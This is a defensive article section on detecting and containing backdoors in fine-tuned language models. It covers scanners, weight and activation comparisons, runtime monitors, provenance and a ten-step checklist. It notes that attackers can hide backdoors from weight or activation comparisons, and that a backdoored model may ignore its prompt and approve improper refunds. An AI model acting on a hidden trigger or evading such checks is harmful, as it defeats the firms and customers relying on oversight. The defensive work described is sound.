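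Their claim that the method needs no knowledge of the attacker's chosen behaviour is only partly true, because Step 4 used one test for fixed sentences and another for insecure code. To look for a backdoor that approves improper refunds, the online shop would need a test for refunds.

Every backdoor in the experiments also came from supervised fine-tuning on poisoned examples, repeated until the model had learned them well. Someone who edits a few neurons by hand gives the model no poisoned text to memorise. A model might memorise poison in pre-training data less well, since it may see each document only once among billions. The results therefore support using the scanner on models that someone has fine-tuned and re-published, but don't show how well it works against the other attacks. Microsoft adds that the scanner needs the model's files, so it can't check a model available only through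 an online service, and recommends it as one layer of defence among several.

Outside tests matter because detectors often do worse than their inventors report. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two rival scanners on their own models, and both had lower detection rates than in the papers that introduced them. Microsoft's scanner may well also do worse when someone else tests it.

### Triggers defined by meaning

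A trigger can be a topic or an attitude rather than a fixed string, and a user could express it in thousands of ways. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) planted a backdoor that responds to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter with a quotation from the villain. They found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples, so a scanner that depends on memorisation might miss this kind of backdoor.

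Their alternative trains a public model to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts don't include the trigger, so the copy learns the normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The defender then runs both models on a larger collection of prompts and reads the prompts on which the models differ most. On a measure where 1 is a perfect ranking of the relevant prompts, this method scored 0.78 for the Harry Potter backdoor, compared with 0.18 for a random order. For a backdoor triggered by a fixed string, it scored 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order.

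The method works only if the larger collection contains something close to the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues had a language model write most of their prompts without telling it about any backdoor, but they also specified a few groups near the triggers by hand. A firm that doesn't know the triggers might get a worse result. Qin, Hua and colleagues had even more help, since they knew what the backdoor did and were looking only for its trigger. They reconstructed meaning-based triggers in simple models but failed in more realistic ones.

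If the suspect model is a fine-tuned version of a public model, the firm can compare the two. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) did this for five kinds of backdoor, including two triggered by a topic, in a four-billion-parameter Qwen model. They translated the main changes in the weights into ranked lists of words. For a model that brings up whales when triggered, a good list has "whale" near the top. The best method put a relevant word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings.

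The researchers knew which word to look for, so that result isn't a detection rate. An auditor would have to notice the word among others that ordinary fine-tuning had made more prominent. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts with normal answers, and some apparent detections turned up in the controls too. They also found that an attacker could hide a backdoor from comparisons of weights or from comparisons of outputs and activity, and no single method resisted both tactics. Using both kinds of comparison would make evasion harder.

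Language models can also be monitored while they run, much as STRIP monitors image classifiers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to detect when a backdoor is about to activate. In controlled experiments, they ranked a triggered input above an ordinary one more than 99% of the time. Such a monitor may stop an attack even if nobody knows the trigger, but it can't give any warning before the trigger appears.

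### Checking again after fine-tuning

A firm that adapts a downloaded model has to repeat its checks on the adapted version. Fine-tuning changes the model's features, so a defence that stores the features of a known backdoor may no longer recognise them. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed Patronus to look for trigger words, which stay the same when the weights change. *BadBone* (May 2026) and *Poison-then-Hide* (November 2026) also describe released models that pass scanners and misbehave only after the user adapts them.

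The second scan should test the model as customers will receive it, including any compression and add-on modules. Keeping the first scan's results makes it easier to compare the two. A suspicious word found only in the second scan suggests that the source is either the firm's own data or a dormant backdoor. Fine-tuning the same download without the suspect data can help show which.

### Protection that doesn't depend on finding the trigger

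Every scanner misses something, and Reese and colleagues consider complete removal of a known backdoor an unsolved problem. They recommend combining careful data sourcing, checks on where models come from, input filtering and continuous monitoring. Some of these measures work even if nobody discovers the trigger.

Data provenance is a record of who produced each example, when, and who handled it afterwards. It lets a firm refuse anonymous sources and remove everything from a contributor who turns out to be dishonest, though it doesn't identify poisoned examples. It also lets the firm limit how much any one person supplies. The backdoor that made GPT-3.5-Turbo answer in German took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. If 1,000 writers each supplied 20 of the online shop's 20,000 conversations, no writer could reach that number alone, but a writer who supplied 500 easily could. The limit wouldn't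 guarantee safety, because some backdoors need fewer examples and several writers could work together.

Signing protects model files in transit. The publisher computes a cryptographic fingerprint of each file and signs the list of fingerprints with a private key. The user recomputes the fingerprints and checks the signature with the publisher's public key. If anyone has changed a single weight, the check fails. The signature should also cover the chat template and configuration files, because an attacker can use them to change a model's behaviour without touching the weights.

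A compressed copy from another uploader has different fingerprints, so the original signature doesn't apply to it. A firm that needs a smaller model is better off downloading the signed original and compressing it itself.

Limits on what a deployed model can do reduce the harm from any backdoor, including one that came from pre-training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that access to tools and sensitive data greatly increases the possible consequences of a backdoor. The limits must be enforced by ordinary software outside the model, since a backdoored model may ignore an instruction in its prompt. The shop's payment system could refuse a refund until the warehouse has scanned the returned parcel. The shop also needs a daily limit on total refunds, because even with a ceiling of $200 per refund, 100 improper refunds at that ceiling would cost $20,000.

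For an agent that runs commands, the equivalent is an isolated machine with no stored passwords and a short list of network addresses it may contact. If the attacker's address isn't on the list, a command to download a script from it fails. The agent could still write a subtle flaw into a program or damage files it is allowed to change, so important changes need a separate review.

### A checklist for a firm that downloads and fine-tunes a model

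The order puts cheap checks before expensive ones, and limits on the model before its first contact with customers.

| Step | What to do | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the model, its accompanying files and every dataset, with their sources. Write down what the finished model will be able to do. | Sources the publisher or data vendor doesn't disclose |
| 2 | Download from the publisher's own account and verify signatures or fingerprints for all files. | Anything the publisher did, or failed to notice, before signing |
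| 3 | Scan the files for malware, use a format that can't run code, and read the chat template. | Backdoors in the weights |
| 4 | Scan the weights with a tool tested on that kind of model. If a public base exists, compare the two. | Triggers and behaviours the tool wasn't designed for, dormant backdoors and many backdoors from pre-training |
| 5 | Check who wrote the fine-tuning data, limit each contributor's share, look for outliers and read a sample. | Small numbers of normal-looking poisoned examples |
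| 6 | Fine-tune, keep the original model and the exact data, then repeat step 4 on the finished version. | The same blind spots as in step 4 |
| 7 | Test the finished model on the actions that would do most harm, with varied wording and with suspicious strings in several positions. | Any trigger that nobody thought to try |
| 8 | Enforce spending, data and network limits in software outside the model, and require approval for serious actions. | Harm within the limits, and bad actions that a reviewer approves |
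| 9 | Log inputs and actions, watch for unusual patterns and prepare a way to switch the model off. | The first successful attacks, and damage that looks like normal work |
| 10 | Repeat the relevant steps whenever the weights, data, template or permissions change. | Backdoors that have escaped every earlier check |
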